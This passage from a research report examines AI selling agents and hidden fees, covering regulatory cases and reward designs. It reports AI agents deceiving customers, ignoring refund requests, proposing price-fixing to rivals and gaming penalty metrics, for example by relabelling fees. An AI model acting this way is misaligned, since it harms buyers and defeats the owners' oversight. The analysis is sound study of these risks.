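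Replacing the options' names with neutral labels tests how much the names influence a choice. Huang and Xiao's sellers could choose between "position A", "position B" and "position C" instead of a listing card, a numbered clause and an appendix. If they chose the appendix from the first period under its usual name, but came to prefer position C only after seeing their accounts, then the name explains the early choice of the appendix and profit explains the later preference for position C. The test is imperfect because a model may recognise a familiar situation from the rest of the prompt. It also does not work for a seller that writes its own listings, because there are no set options to relabel.

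The cleanest test uses a learner that starts with no knowledge, such as a Q-learner, because it has nothing to imitate. But a Q-learner chooses from a fixed set of actions, so the test could show only that a program can learn to charge late fees, not that it would invent them.

Here is how the main experiments fare on these tests.

| Evidence | What the tests suggest |
|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners | Discovery, because they started with no knowledge and no option labelled "punish" |
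| Affonso's Q-learning sellers | Learning from reward, but with manipulation supplied as an action |
| El and Zou's sales pitches | False claims before training, and slightly more afterwards |
| Miceli-Barone and colleagues' hagglers | Some dishonesty before training, and clearly more afterwards |
| Huang and Xiao's car rental sellers | Mostly tendencies of the model, because replacing it nearly eliminated the fees |
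| Erlei and Meub's expert sellers | No learning needed, because they planned to cheat in markets with only one round |
| Vending-Bench sellers | Probably not learning from reward, because misleading emails became rarer over time |
| Web pages and shop components | Imitation, because there were no sales |

Nothing in the table shows a language model discovering a hidden fee from reward alone. The closest case is Huang and Xiao's, in which sellers changed their behavior when renters did not read the terms, but those sellers chose from a labelled menu.

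### How habit and reward combine

Training can only strengthen what a model already writes sometimes, so Tran and Yu's models never learned to start price wars without help. Prior knowledge leads a model to try a practice occasionally, and reward can then make the practice common.

The online shop from earlier shows how this could happen. There, 4.5% of visitors buy when a fee appears at checkout and 4.0% when the full price appears from the start. Suppose a language model writes the listings, and each round of training makes it produce the two kinds in proportion to their sales. The odds of a late fee then grow by a factor of 4.5/4.0 = 1.125 per round. If the model begins with late fees in 1% of its listings, they reach half of all listings after n rounds, where

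(0.01/0.99) × 1.125ⁿ = 1, so n ≈ 39.

Now suppose the model initially includes a late fee in only one listing in 100,000 and writes 10,000 listings per round. There is about a 90% chance that the first round contains no late fees, in which case training has no examples of them to reinforce.

The same calculation can also show late fees becoming less common. If buyers have learned from a rival's advertising to expect the fee, and only 3.8% now buy from a listing with a late fee, the factor is 0.95. The share of late fees then shrinks slowly, taking about 14 rounds to halve from a low starting point.

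### What this changes for prevention

If a seller agent learned to hide fees because doing so raised profit, adding refunds, lost customers and fines to its reward can correct it. This doesn't work for a model that hides fees because of its earlier training and receives no further training. Its owner would have to choose a different model, check each listing before publishing it, or change the instructions. In Chen and colleagues' follow-up, instructions that listed human values to respect lowered the share of deceptive components, but not by a statistically significant amount.

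A small shop may have too few visitors for a bandit algorithm to learn that revealing a fee late increases profit, but a language model can write such a fee into the shop's first listing out of habit, and do the same for every other shop that uses the model.

Removing the habit only delays hidden fees if the reward still favours them. In the example above, late fees reach half of all listings in round 39 when their starting share is 1%, and in about round 78 when it is 0.01%. A developer who trains a model on sales therefore has to correct the reward too, and keep checking the listings during training.

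The distinction matters much less to the buyer. A renter charged an unexpected £40 at the desk loses the same amount whether the software copied the fee from old contracts or found it by trial and error. But a trick the software found itself could be harder to recognise than a copied one, which the renter may have seen before, and regulators might not have listed it yet.

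## What do the regulatory cases show about who chose the hidden fee?

Regulators can sometimes obtain evidence that outside researchers can't, such as the emails, test results and memos behind a hidden charge. The FTC's case against Amazon has a particularly full record. In 2023, the agency accused the company of enrolling millions of people in its Prime subscription without their consent. According to the FTC, Amazon staff tested clearer designs, and executives rejected them because fewer people signed up.

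### Amazon Prime

At the time of the lawsuit, Prime cost $14.99 a month or $139 a year. Amazon offered it on a page that shoppers could not skip on the way to the checkout. In 2018, a large orange button on that page read "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping". Pressing it started a free trial that renewed automatically at the full price. To decline, shoppers had to find a less noticeable link. The price and the automatic renewal were in small print.

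According to the FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023), people could join Amazon Prime with one or two clicks, but cancelling on a computer took at least six clicks across four pages with fifteen options. The "End Membership" button only opened the cancellation process. On the last page, one of five options ended the membership immediately. Amazon named the process "Iliad", like Homer's epic about the Trojan War, and kept it largely unchanged in the US from 2016 until about April 2023.

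The FTC described four attempts to make signing up clearer:

- **2018:** Staff showed a small group of US customers a button reading "Start your 30-day FREE trial", a plain "No Thanks" link, and the price outside the small print. Subscriptions fell, and the department in charge of Prime ended the project.
- **2019:** A senior executive, Russell Grandinetti, read a memo stating that "customers sign up without knowing they did". He told staff to improve the page, but only "while not hurting signups".
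- **2020:** In September, Amazon gave US shoppers a proper "No thanks" button, a visible price and a clearer sign-up button. Subscriptions fell again. By November Prime was on course to miss its financial goals, and in December executives reversed the changes.
- **2021:** Two executives approved a memo that advised against abrupt changes because of the "shock to business performance". In March the FTC demanded information about the sign-up and cancellation pages, and around May Amazon decided to change them.

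These are one side's allegations. Amazon and its executives settled without admitting guilt, according to Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025). But shortly before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by collecting customers' billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. He also rejected Amazon's argument that the law was too vague, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *FTC settles with Amazon over enrollment and cancellation processes for Prime memberships* (2025). He left the jury to decide whether cancelling was simple enough.

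Amazon settled in September 2025, in the first week of the trial, agreeing to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimated that 35 million people were affected, so the average refund would be about $43, or roughly three monthly payments. The $2.5 billion total is a tenth of what Prime fees brought in each year. Amazon must also show a clear button for declining Prime and let people cancel by the same method they used to join. It must keep a record of every version of its sign-up and cancellation screens, including hidden links and text that appears only when the cursor passes over it, according to Proskauer's *Beyond the click to cancel rule*.

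People made the choices here, but much as a learning algorithm would. Amazon judged the Prime department by its number of subscribers, and the cancellation process by how many cancellations it prevented. When Amazon tried the clearer page, it recorded fewer sign-ups and went back to the old one, as a bandit algorithm rewarded for sign-ups would have done. A separate design department, which Amazon judged partly by how many customer frustrations it removed, wanted the clearer page but had no authority to impose it. A 2020 memo by Prime's own staff called the company's approach "short sighted" because its experiments had focused on members and sign-ups.

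Amazon's executives also heard objections from employees, which a bandit algorithm given only sign-up figures would not have received. One employee wrote to a vice president that "we are not even telling customers what they are signing up for". Another pointed out that an unexpected $12.99 could have been a family's grocery money. In the FTC's account, the executives acted on the sign-up figures despite these objections until regulators intervened. One of them, Neil Lindsay, reportedly told designers that people who joined unknowingly would see what a great programme Prime was and stay.

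### Ticket fees and driving lessons

People also chose the fees shown late in the purchase in StubHub's US case, where staff adopted them after the 2015 experiment. The UK case revealed less about who made the decisions. In November 2025, the CMA began investigating whether Ticketbis, which runs StubHub's UK site, included all mandatory fees in the first price customers saw. It closed the case seven months later with a fine of £889,200, according to the CMA's *StubHub UK* (2025). The fine would have been about £1.48 million without the 40% discount Ticketbis received for admitting the infringement and settling. Ticketbis must also refund customers more than £590,000, according to Lewis Silkin's *Another costly penalty as CMA continues its drip pricing crackdown* (2026).

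The CMA had issued its first fine for drip pricing under the same powers in April 2026. The case concerned two driving schools owned by the AA, a British motoring company. Their websites left a mandatory £3 booking fee out of the first price they showed. Duane Morris' *Driving away drip pricing* (2026) puts the fine at £4.2 million and the refunds at more than £760,000, for over 80,000 learner drivers. The fine was more than five times the refunds, which averaged about £9.50 each, so the average customer had paid the fee about three times.

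In both cases, the CMA was mainly concerned with what customers saw. It could decide whether a booking fee was missing from the first price without establishing whether a manager, a designer or a testing program had left it out. Neither outcome depended on whether software had made the choice, so neither settles how a regulator would set the penalty for a fee that an agent devised.

The ticket resale company viagogo has not settled. On 19 November 2026, the CMA (2026) announced a provisional finding that viagogo had added taxes and booking fees late in the purchase on three websites. The period under investigation was still running for one of them. The finding does not establish that viagogo broke the law. Viagogo can inspect the evidence, respond and attend a hearing. A three-person group will then decide the case, and viagogo can appeal the decision in court.

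In June 2026 the CMA also fined the retailer Marks Electrical £720,000, partly for opting customers into extra charges without their express consent, a practice that resembles the pre-ticked bundle in Huang and Xiao's car rental market. Cochrane (2026) reports in *Direct consumer enforcement* that by October the CMA had opened 20 investigations under its new powers and settled seven of the eight online pricing cases it launched in November 2025.

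### Which hidden charges the rules cover

The UK cases are based on the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 (DMCC Act), which applies to most consumer markets. US federal rules are narrower. Baker McKenzie's *United States FTC proposes enforcement framework for personalized pricing* (2026) summarises two of them, the FTC's fee rule and the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), which the FTC used against Amazon.

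| Rule | Where it applies | What the seller must do |
|---|---|---|
| FTC fee rule, in force since 12 May 2025 | Live-event tickets and short-term lodging in the US | Show the total price |
| ROSCA | Online subscriptions in the US | Disclose the terms before taking payment details, obtain informed consent and make cancelling simple |
| California's SB 478, in force since July 2024 | Most consumer goods and services in the state | Advertise a price that includes all mandatory charges except taxes and reasonable shipping costs |
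| UK DMCC Act, consumer rules in force since April 2025 | Most consumer goods and services | Include all mandatory charges, including delivery, in the price |

The FTC also tried to introduce a broader "click to cancel" rule for subscriptions, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025. The UK will bring in subscription rules in January 2027 that should make cancelling easier.

The UK rules ban the late pick-up fee in the car hire example outright. In the US, the FTC's fee rule doesn't cover car hire, so the agency would have to show that omitting the fee was unfair or deceptive under section 5 of the FTC Act, which applies to businesses generally.

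Delivery charges also vary, but the CMA's open letter of 2 November 2026, *Online retailers* (2026), reminded shops that the total price must include mandatory delivery fees. According to Nordqvist's *UK competition regulator tells retailers to show mandatory delivery fees upfront* (2026), when a buyer has to pay for delivery, shops should include at least the lowest available charge wherever they quote a price. The letter also covers marketplaces, comparison sites and search engines, so a seller on a site like Pricewatch would have to list its $1 memory module with the $40 delivery fee at $41.

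Rules on all-in prices do less about the charges in Gabaix and Laibson's model, because they cover only mandatory fees. A renter can avoid the fuel charge by filling the tank, so the company does not have to add it to the daily rate. Hiding the charge could still be a misleading omission, but a regulator would have to judge how important the charge was and how clearly the company disclosed it. Complicated tariffs are also harder to regulate. A UK seller that can't reasonably calculate the total in advance is allowed to explain how it will calculate the price instead. A toll tariff could meet that requirement and still be very hard to compare with a competitor's.

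The FTC may also act against a price that buyers can see in full. On 19 August 2026 it proposed a policy on companies that secretly vary prices according to what they think each customer will pay (Durbin, 2026, *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing*). Under the proposal, failing to disclose that a price is personalised, on what basis and with which types of data "is likely to constitute an unfair or deceptive act" (PPC Land, *Retailers face FTC enforcement over undisclosed personalized pricing*). One of the FTC's examples is a food delivery company that charges more to people whose data suggests they are less able to leave home.

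Personalised prices fall outside the earlier definition of obfuscation. But according to Steptoe's *I always feel like somebody's watching me*, the FTC argues that buyers who don't know a price is personalised may not look elsewhere or refuse it. That is a reason to treat the personalisation itself as one of the terms. The FTC acknowledges that it can't prohibit personalised pricing in all circumstances. Even if it adopts the policy, it could not recover money on the basis of the policy alone, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

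### Does the seller have to mean it?

In general, regulators in the US, UK and EU do not have to prove that a seller meant to mislead. The tests for deception and unfairness under section 5 of the FTC Act both concern the effect on buyers. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that harm.

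In the UK, the CMA can act when a seller leaves a mandatory charge out of an offer, even if the omission did not change anyone's decision to buy. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive requires member states to let courts or authorities stop an unfair practice without proof of intention or negligence. The EU's Court of Justice applied this principle strictly in 2015, in a case about the Hungarian cable company UPC. An employee had given one customer the wrong date for the end of a billing period, so he briefly paid two providers at once. The court held that the company's intent was irrelevant, as was the fact that the error affected only one person.

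That case is a close human parallel to a language model mistakenly giving a customer the wrong refund policy. A company could not defend itself simply by showing that the model did not intend to deceive or that the error happened only once.

The penalty can still depend on what people knew. To obtain a civil penalty in the US against a company that broke an FTC rule or ROSCA, the FTC must show that the company knew its conduct was unlawful, or that the circumstances imply it knew. Executives may have to pay personally if they controlled the practice and knew about it or recklessly ignored it. Amazon's memos were therefore useful to the FTC, even though it did not need them to prove that the sign-up page was deceptive. The two executives in the settlement paid nothing, but they must comply with its terms for three years.

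### Why price fixing is different

Laws against price fixing apply only when competitors agree or coordinate in some way. US law refers to a contract, combination or conspiracy. EU and UK law also cover "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly coordinate without a formal agreement. A company that watches its rivals and independently decides not to undercut them generally doesn't break these laws, even if buyers pay more.

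Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners are hard to fit into this framework because they never communicated and each responded only to past prices. If two companies ran such programs independently, a regulator might find high prices and punishment for undercutting but no agreement. The sellers' conduct in Vending-Bench Arena would be easier to prosecute, because some of them emailed competitors to propose a minimum price. If companies had deployed those agents, the emails could be evidence of an agreement, although a court would still have to decide whether to attribute them to the companies.

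A seller acting alone can break the law on hidden fees. If a bandit algorithm learns to move a mandatory charge to the checkout, a regulator only has to compare the first price shown with the last. It doesn't have to investigate the seller's competitors or how the algorithm works. Autonomous software therefore creates a smaller gap in consumer law than in competition law.

### A company whose agent hides a fee without orders

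Under the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026), a business is responsible for what its AI agent does in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The business can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. In one of the CMA's examples, an agent runs a marketing campaign, and its advertisements must include all unavoidable charges in the price.

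This means that a shop owner who published the fake customer reviews ChatGPT wrote for participants in Krauß and colleagues' study would be responsible for them, even though the participants never asked for fake reviews. A company whose agent ignored hundreds of valid refund requests, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in Vending-Bench, could not blame the model's developer. The CMA expects businesses to correct an agent that mishandles refunds.

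An owner who gave the agent only a profit goal might truthfully say that nobody ordered the hidden fee. That could help the owner argue for a smaller penalty, but the owner would still have to stop the practice and might have to refund customers. The argument also weakens over time. Suppose weekly reports from the online shop's bandit show that the drip display outsells the all-in one. A manager who reads them and leaves the bandit running knows, roughly as Amazon's executives did after their tests, that the clearer page sells less.

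Ignoring the report may not help the company. The fee is visible on its website, and customers will probably complain about it, so a US court could decide that the circumstances implied knowledge. In its guidance, the CMA also expects businesses to test an agent before using it, have someone with suitable experience check its work regularly, and act quickly when something goes wrong. A business that skips these steps may find it hard to present the fee as an unforeseeable accident.

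Regulators would find the number of sellers harder to deal with than the question of intent. If thousands of small shops used a language model that routinely added fees late in the purchase, each shop would be responsible for its own listings, even if none of the owners had chosen the practice. By comparison, the CMA opened 20 investigations in the first 18 months of its new powers.

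## Which objectives keep a profit-seeking agent from obfuscating?

An owner who is responsible for an agent's hidden fees has good reason to change the agent's goal before a regulator acts. In the online shop from earlier, the drip display earns ten cents more per visitor than the all-in one, so the agent will prefer it unless using it costs the agent more than $2.22 per order. The owner can try to make the agent bear that cost, forbid the display, ask the agent to be honest or retrain the model.

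### Counting profit over a longer period

Suppose showing the fee late drives away customers who would have brought the shop another $3 of profit per order, spread evenly over the next year. A reward that covers three months includes only $0.75 of this loss, so the agent keeps the drip display. The reward has to cover about nine months for the included loss to exceed $2.22.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) tested a similar idea with shopping assistants. The assistant could see the prices and features of three products, while the customer, played by a larger language model, had to ask about them. A purchase scored −1 if the product lacked what the customer needed and up to 1 if it was the cheapest suitable one, while buying nothing scored 0.

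The researchers first trained Llama-2-7B on ratings that customers gave right after the conversation. Satisfaction rose, but the average score fell below zero, meaning that customers would, on average, have done better to buy nothing. In one case, the trained assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K screens when neither did. When customers instead rated the assistant after learning how the purchase had turned out, both satisfaction and the score rose.

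These assistants were rewarded for ratings rather than profit, and hindsight helps only with problems that customers eventually discover. A longer period also doesn't help if hiding the fee is profitable in the long run. StubHub found no sign that showing fees late drove buyers away over the following 12 months, so the practice would still have looked better after a year of data. Some Vending-Bench sellers withheld refunds even though their score covered a full year.

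Long-run results are also hard to use as a reward. According to *Position* (2026), an essay on training language models for people's well-being, developers rarely measure such results and struggle to turn them into frequent training signals. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a recommendation system that would ideally learn to bring users back but instead learns from a substitute based on what they do sooner. A more patient agent may also be better at keeping prices high, as Calvano and colleagues' more patient learners were.

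### Charging the agent for complaints

The owner could instead deduct the harm to buyers from the agent's reward, using complaints to measure it. Suppose each drip order does $20 of harm, counting the fee, the wasted time and purchases that people regret, but only 5% of that harm shows up in complaints. The shop then measures $1 of harm per order, and if it deducts that amount, the drip display still has a $1.22 advantage per order. To reverse that advantage, the penalty has to exceed 2.22 times the measured harm.

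In general, if hiding the fee earns g per order and causes harm H, of which a share s surfaces, the multiplier must exceed g/(s × H).

| Share of the $20 harm that surfaces | Measured harm per order | Penalty needed per dollar of measured harm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $10.00 | More than $0.22 |
| 5% | $1.00 | More than $2.22 |
| 1% | $0.20 | More than $11.11 |
| None | $0 | No penalty is enough |

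The owner has to choose one multiplier without knowing which row applies. Suppose it is 3. If 5% of a fee's harm surfaces, the penalty is $3 per order, which is more than the $2.22 the agent gains from the fee. But the agent might be able to relabel the fee "taxes and charges", which fewer buyers question. If only 1% of the harm then surfaces, the penalty falls to $0.60 and the agent keeps $1.62. The relabelled fee would be profitable even if it did twice as much harm. A bandit algorithm that tries both versions will settle on the relabelled one, although nobody rewarded it for secrecy.

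The agent may also be able to influence the measurement. If the owner penalises refunds paid, an agent that handles refunds can avoid the penalty by refusing them. Claude Opus 4.7 would have incurred no such penalty in Vending-Bench, where it ignored hundreds of refund requests. The refund prompt in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* creates this incentive by counting each cash refund against the agent's performance, and many models responded by lying to customers. It is safer to count refunds that customers request or are owed, using records the agent can't change.

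In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested complaint penalties on language models that wrote listings for real products. Each seller saw only some of a product's attributes and could add others, true or invented. Complaints lowered a seller's star rating, which reduced its sales. Satisfied buyers sometimes complained by mistake, so a flat penalty on every complaint reduced honest sellers' sales by 9%.

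The alternative method ignores complaints up to roughly the rate that honest sellers receive. Above that rate, it penalises highly rated sellers up to 4.6 times as heavily as the lowest rated, because buyers check trusted sellers' claims less and so complain less often. As in the table, rarer complaints require a larger multiplier. Honest sellers kept all their sales. The method fails when misled buyers complain barely more often than satisfied ones.

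The penalty reduced dishonest sellers' sales but, by itself, barely changed what they wrote. A bandit algorithm would have responded because the lost sales would have lowered its reward, but a language model with fixed weights has to infer from its prompt that its claims caused the loss. Yang and colleagues therefore used a note, added after any round in which a seller's rating fell, to ask the seller to reconsider its recent changes, without mentioning honesty. When the note's lesson stayed in the prompt for the rest of the run, the share of added claims that were false fell by about 60 percentage points for the two worst models, and by 17 and 34 points for the others.

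Penalties also don't reward a seller for being clearer. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026) makes this argument about suppliers who rewrite their web pages to attract AI search engines, and proposes a capped ranking bonus for adding verifiable facts. The shop's owner could similarly reward the agent for showing the full price first. A bonus of more than ten cents per visitor would make the all-in display the better choice for the agent, no matter how few buyers complain about the other one.

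### Giving weight to what buyers gain or lose

A more direct approach is to reward the agent for profit plus some fraction of consumer surplus (what a purchase is worth to buyers minus its price). If the owner could observe the full $20 of harm, a weight of just over 0.11 would be enough to discourage obfuscation, because 0.111 × $20 is $2.22.

The weight has to be much larger if the fee only moves money from the buyer to the seller. The buyer then loses exactly what the seller gains, so hiding the fee raises the agent's score at any weight below 1. But above 1, the agent would also score higher by cutting every price, eventually to zero, because each dollar it gave up would count as more than a dollar for the buyer.

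Erlei and Meub found that a fairness prompt nearly ended undertreatment by their GPT-5.1 sellers, but also led them to give the thorough treatment to many more buyers who needed only the cheap one. Sellers told to value efficiency attracted buyers, but with prices the researchers call ruinously low.

Consumer surplus is also hard to observe. A seller knows what buyers paid but not what the product was worth to them, and asking them has the same problem that Liang and colleagues found with ratings.

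A simpler target is the gap between the first price a buyer sees and the price they pay, which the shop can calculate from its own records. If a $10 fee is revealed late in the purchase, charging the agent 23 cents for each dollar of the gap makes the drip display unprofitable, even if no buyer notices the fee. Like the legal rules on all-in prices, this penalty would miss avoidable charges and confusing tariffs.

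### Forbidding the practice

Since the owner can measure the gap between the first price and the full price, they can also prohibit it. A separate program could refuse to publish any offer whose first price leaves out a mandatory charge. The program would block the offer however many extra sales it might bring, and the owner wouldn't need to estimate harm or decide how heavily to penalize the gap.

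Sellers may recover lost fee revenue in other ways, though not always harmful ones. In the car rental market Huang and Xiao studied, sellers made up for lost fees partly by raising the daily rate, which renters could see. Letting a pricing tool decide on fees is no substitute for a rule, since the tool in that market dropped only fees that were no longer profitable.

A rule covers only the cases its author thought of, and this one misses the same cases as a charge on the price difference. Rules about wording could cover some of them, but they are harder to enforce than rules about numbers, because a program can compare two prices more reliably than it can judge whether a paragraph is misleading.

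### Asking for honesty

An instruction to be honest is easy to add, but it often fails when the agent also has a reason to mislead, as it did in El and Zou's sales training. Yang and colleagues tried six wordings of an honesty instruction on four models under pressure to win sales by any means. Between 43% and 93% of the claims the models added were still false, compared with 82% to 99% without the instruction. Only the wording that described the reputation penalty for lying made a large difference, and it worked on just two of the models.

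In the second part of *Deception at Scale* (2026), Chen and colleagues tested instructions on two models, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which designed six kinds of shop component, from sale banners to search panels. The models produced 72 components for each instruction.

| Instruction | Components with a deceptive design | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 54.2% |
| Follow principles of usable design | 41 | 56.9% |
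| Avoid deceptive or manipulative designs | 35 | 48.6% |
| Follow six rules that define deceptive design | 33 | 45.8% |
| Follow twelve rules based on human values | 28 | 38.9% |

The values prompt worked best. Its rules included protecting users' economic interests, ensuring informed consent and helping users feel "calm and in control". Chen and colleagues suggest that models could turn these values into specific design choices. For example, one model cited informed consent as its reason for using a "View Details" button instead of "Buy Now".

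The differences in the table are not statistically significant (p = 0.21), and the whole improvement from the values prompt came from Gemini, whose deceptive components fell from 22 to 11 out of 36, while DeepSeek's stayed at 17. The study also did not combine the instructions with a business goal, so it is unclear whether the values prompt would have the same effect alongside one. The study provides little evidence about fees, because the annotators found only four cases of sneaking in the 216 components made with the three new instructions.

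The choice of model may matter more than the wording, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never lied in the customer-service study.

### Retraining the model

Further training can change a model's behavior, but the effect depends on what the developer rewards. In the customer-service study, Llama-3.1-8B lied less after training on conversations in which the system's records showed that the customer received what they were owed. Training on conversations that a judge model had marked as free of lies made no clear difference; the lying rate went from 47% to 45%.

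The second kind of training may have made the remaining lies more effective. In test conversations without business pressure, the share of lies that succeeded rose from 41% to 76%. It rose by a similar amount, to 77%, when the researchers trained the model on conversations marked as containing lies, so the training material probably caused the increase, not the direction of the reward. These estimates are imprecise. A developer who tracked only how often the model lied would have missed the change.

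Another method adjusts a small part of the model's internal activity as it writes. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) applies this to a sales agent that talks to a buyer for three rounds about a product with known flaws. Pushing the agent towards honesty reduced its sales, but it generally still sold more than unadjusted agents that were equally honest.

Dishonesty doesn't always increase profit. In the haggling game of Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the five models without profit training misled buyers about their limits. Yet sellers that knew the buyer's limit captured only 28% to 42% of the amount the two sides were bargaining over, a smaller share than the less-informed buyers got.

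In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen 3.5 9B for what they call "economic alignment", which means keeping markets stable and protecting people from fraud. They trained it in two simulated markets. In one, five firms sell the same product and can undercut each other until they go bankrupt. In the other, twelve sellers offer used cars to twelve buyers, and a dishonest agent controls several of the sellers. This agent advertises poor cars as good ones and replaces any seller identity whose reputation falls too low.

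| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Market stability score | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Fraudulent sellers detected | 88% | 92% |
| Overall economic alignment score | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The overall score averages stability, integrity, welfare and profit, each measured relative to the best model tested. The trained model ranked first of 20 models, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.60) and GPT-5.4 (0.38). A much smaller model can therefore outperform general-purpose ones on this measure if developers train it to.

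But none of this training made a seller more honest. In the car market, Karten and colleagues trained a buyer to be suspicious and left the dishonest seller unchanged. In the other market, they trained a firm to hold its price above cost, and prices settled at about $2 for a product that cost the firm $1. This prevented bankruptcies, but buyers might reasonably prefer cheaper goods. A high score for economic alignment is little help in predicting whether a model would hide a fee.

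### A sales agent trained with limits

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports the largest field test of a trained sales agent. Tannenbaum, the paper's only author, is the founder and chief executive of AISO Boost, the company behind the agent, Javo. He states that the study had no independent statistical review, registration or outside ethics approval.

The company trained Javo from the open model Qwen3-32B on 4.6 million commercial conversations. Part of the training favoured replies that were followed by a purchase, a booking or other progress over replies that were followed by the customer stalling or leaving. Another 34,000 examples taught it limits, such as not inventing discounts or making claims absent from the shop's catalogue.

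From May to September 2026, the study randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to Javo, to an agent based on GPT-5.2 or to no agent. On 20 of the sites, it also assigned some visitors to human staff. Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent. Among visitors who wrote to an agent, purchases and other conversions were 21.6% higher with Javo than with the GPT-5.2 agent. The study set limits on returns, complaints, unsupported claims and pressure tactics such as false scarcity, and Javo stayed within all of them.

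| Measure | Javo | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Orders returned | 4.0% | 4.1% with no agent |
| Bookings cancelled | 11.9% | 12.2% with no agent |
| Complaints per 1,000 visitors | 0.18 | 0.20 with no agent |
| Agent messages with unsupported claims | 0.15% | 0.56% with GPT-5.2 |
| Agent messages with pressure tactics | 0.01% | 0.05% with GPT-5.2 |
| Unauthorised offers | 0 | 3 with GPT-5.2 |

Training a model to sell therefore need not raise measured deception. The results may differ from El and Zou's because both of Tannenbaum's agents were instructed not to use dark patterns, and a filter checked prices, discounts and policy statements before customers saw them. Every visitor who used Javo met a version with these protections, so the field test cannot show the effect of sales training alone.

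In an offline comparison, Javo scored slightly higher on a sales test when trained without the examples that taught limits, at 7.13 out of 10 instead of 7.01. But its success rate on customer-service tasks that required following a shop's policies fell from the original model's 65% to 58%, whereas with the examples it rose to 73%. Those tasks measure whether an agent can do its job within the rules, which is related to honesty but not the same.

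Some of the revenue figures are hard to reconcile. Visitors had the same experience with either agent until they sent a message, and only about 8% did. Yet Tannenbaum reports that revenue across all visitors was 16.9% higher with Javo than with GPT-5.2. A 21.6% rise in purchases could produce that only if the 8% accounted for more than three-quarters of revenue or Javo's customers also placed much larger orders.

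The auditors also did not look for hidden fees. They checked a sample of conversations for false statements, unauthorised offers and pressure, but had no category for omitted charges. An agent that quoted a hotel's basic room rate and never mentioned the resort fee could have passed, as long as the rate matched the hotel's data. Returns and complaints might not have revealed the omission either, because guests who never noticed the fee would not have complained about it.

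## Which market rules and oversight remove the gain from obfuscation?

An owner who profits from hidden fees has little reason to change the agent's objective, but market rules don't depend on the owner's goodwill. A learning agent gains nothing from a hidden fee that brings in no extra sales. If a law or a platform blocks offers with hidden fees, it doesn't matter whether the agent discovered the practice or copied it.

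The most direct rule limits the displays an agent can choose from. The online shop from earlier had 60 possible displays, from five fee sizes, four points at which to reveal the fee and three names for it. If one of those points is the first page, a law requiring all-in prices leaves only the 15 displays that reveal the fee there. The law also applies to the shop's competitors, so the shop does not lose customers to a site whose prices only look lower.

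### What happened when fees moved into the first price

From 1 July 2024, the California law AB 537 required short-term lodging providers to include mandatory fees in advertised prices. *Clearing the Fog* (Jin, Wagman and Xing, 2026) compared Airbnb's market in San Diego and San Francisco with similar homes in Seattle and Chicago around that date. Average daily rates in the two Californian cities rose by 4.8% relative to the others, according to *Upfront rental prices changed competition as nightly rates rose in a study* (Nordqvist, 2026). Guests also became more sensitive to price. Listings that relied heavily on cleaning fees were more likely to leave the site, and better listings were more likely to stay.

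The higher average does not mean that every host charged more. Suppose a neighbourhood has two homes at $150 a night and two at $200. If one of the cheaper homes leaves because it made its money from a cleaning fee, the average rises from $175 to $183, also an increase of 4.8%, though no host has changed a price. Using a model of guests' choices, Jin and colleagues estimate that guests gained on average even after the rise in rates, but the gains varied by ZIP code.

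The comparison may understate the effect of showing total prices to everyone. Airbnb changed its display for users in California, not for all users looking at Californian homes. According to the travel news site Skift (2024), a guest in Connecticut who booked a home in Los Angeles would still see the old display unless they turned on the optional total-price display. Many people who booked in San Diego may therefore have seen no change, while Californians who booked in Chicago did.

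Airbnb had made a similar change in Europe after the European Commission demanded clearer fees. From January 2019, people browsing from the EU saw the total price per night, while everyone else still saw the cleaning fee only later. In *Cleanin' It Up*, Tran, Madio and colleagues (2026) studied how hosts in London responded. Hosts with many EU guests had the most reason to cut their cleaning fees, but their fees still rose by about £1.32, compared with about £1.97 at other listings. The difference was only 1% to 1.5% of the average fee. An earlier version of the study, *Transparency of Add-On Fees on Peer-to-Peer Platforms*, put it at 2% to 4%.

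Some hosts raised their nightly rates instead. About 27% of the London listings never charged a cleaning fee. Suppose the host of one charges £100 a night, and a neighbour charges £90 plus a £60 fee for a three-night stay. The host's advertised rate is £10 higher, but the fee brings the neighbour's price to £110 a night, which makes the host £10 cheaper, a swing of £20. Tran and colleagues estimated this swing for each listing. The quarter of listings with the largest swings raised their prices by about £7.80 more than the rest, or 6% to 7%. Experienced hosts with Airbnb's "Superhost" status did not react this way, and neither did hosts in New York, where Airbnb still showed fees late. The less experienced London hosts had apparently overlooked their competitors' fees, just as guests had. According to UNLV, where one of the researchers works, the higher rates led to fewer bookings in some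 cases.

Pricing software that reads competitors' advertised prices could mistake them for full prices, and all-in prices would correct that. But software that can see exactly what a rival charges can also detect and punish a price cut more easily.

Buyers can benefit from visible fees even if prices do not fall. In Jain and Whitmeyer's model, shoppers prefer to see prices early even when there is only one seller. A shopper who has already put effort into learning that they like a product is easier to overcharge, and a shopper who expects this will examine products less carefully. Visible totals also save time. Mahoney, in *NYC hotel junk fee crackdown will save millions*, projects that New York City's rule on hotel fees will save between $46.4 million and $67.4 million worth of search time in 2026.

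### Gaps that an all-in rule leaves

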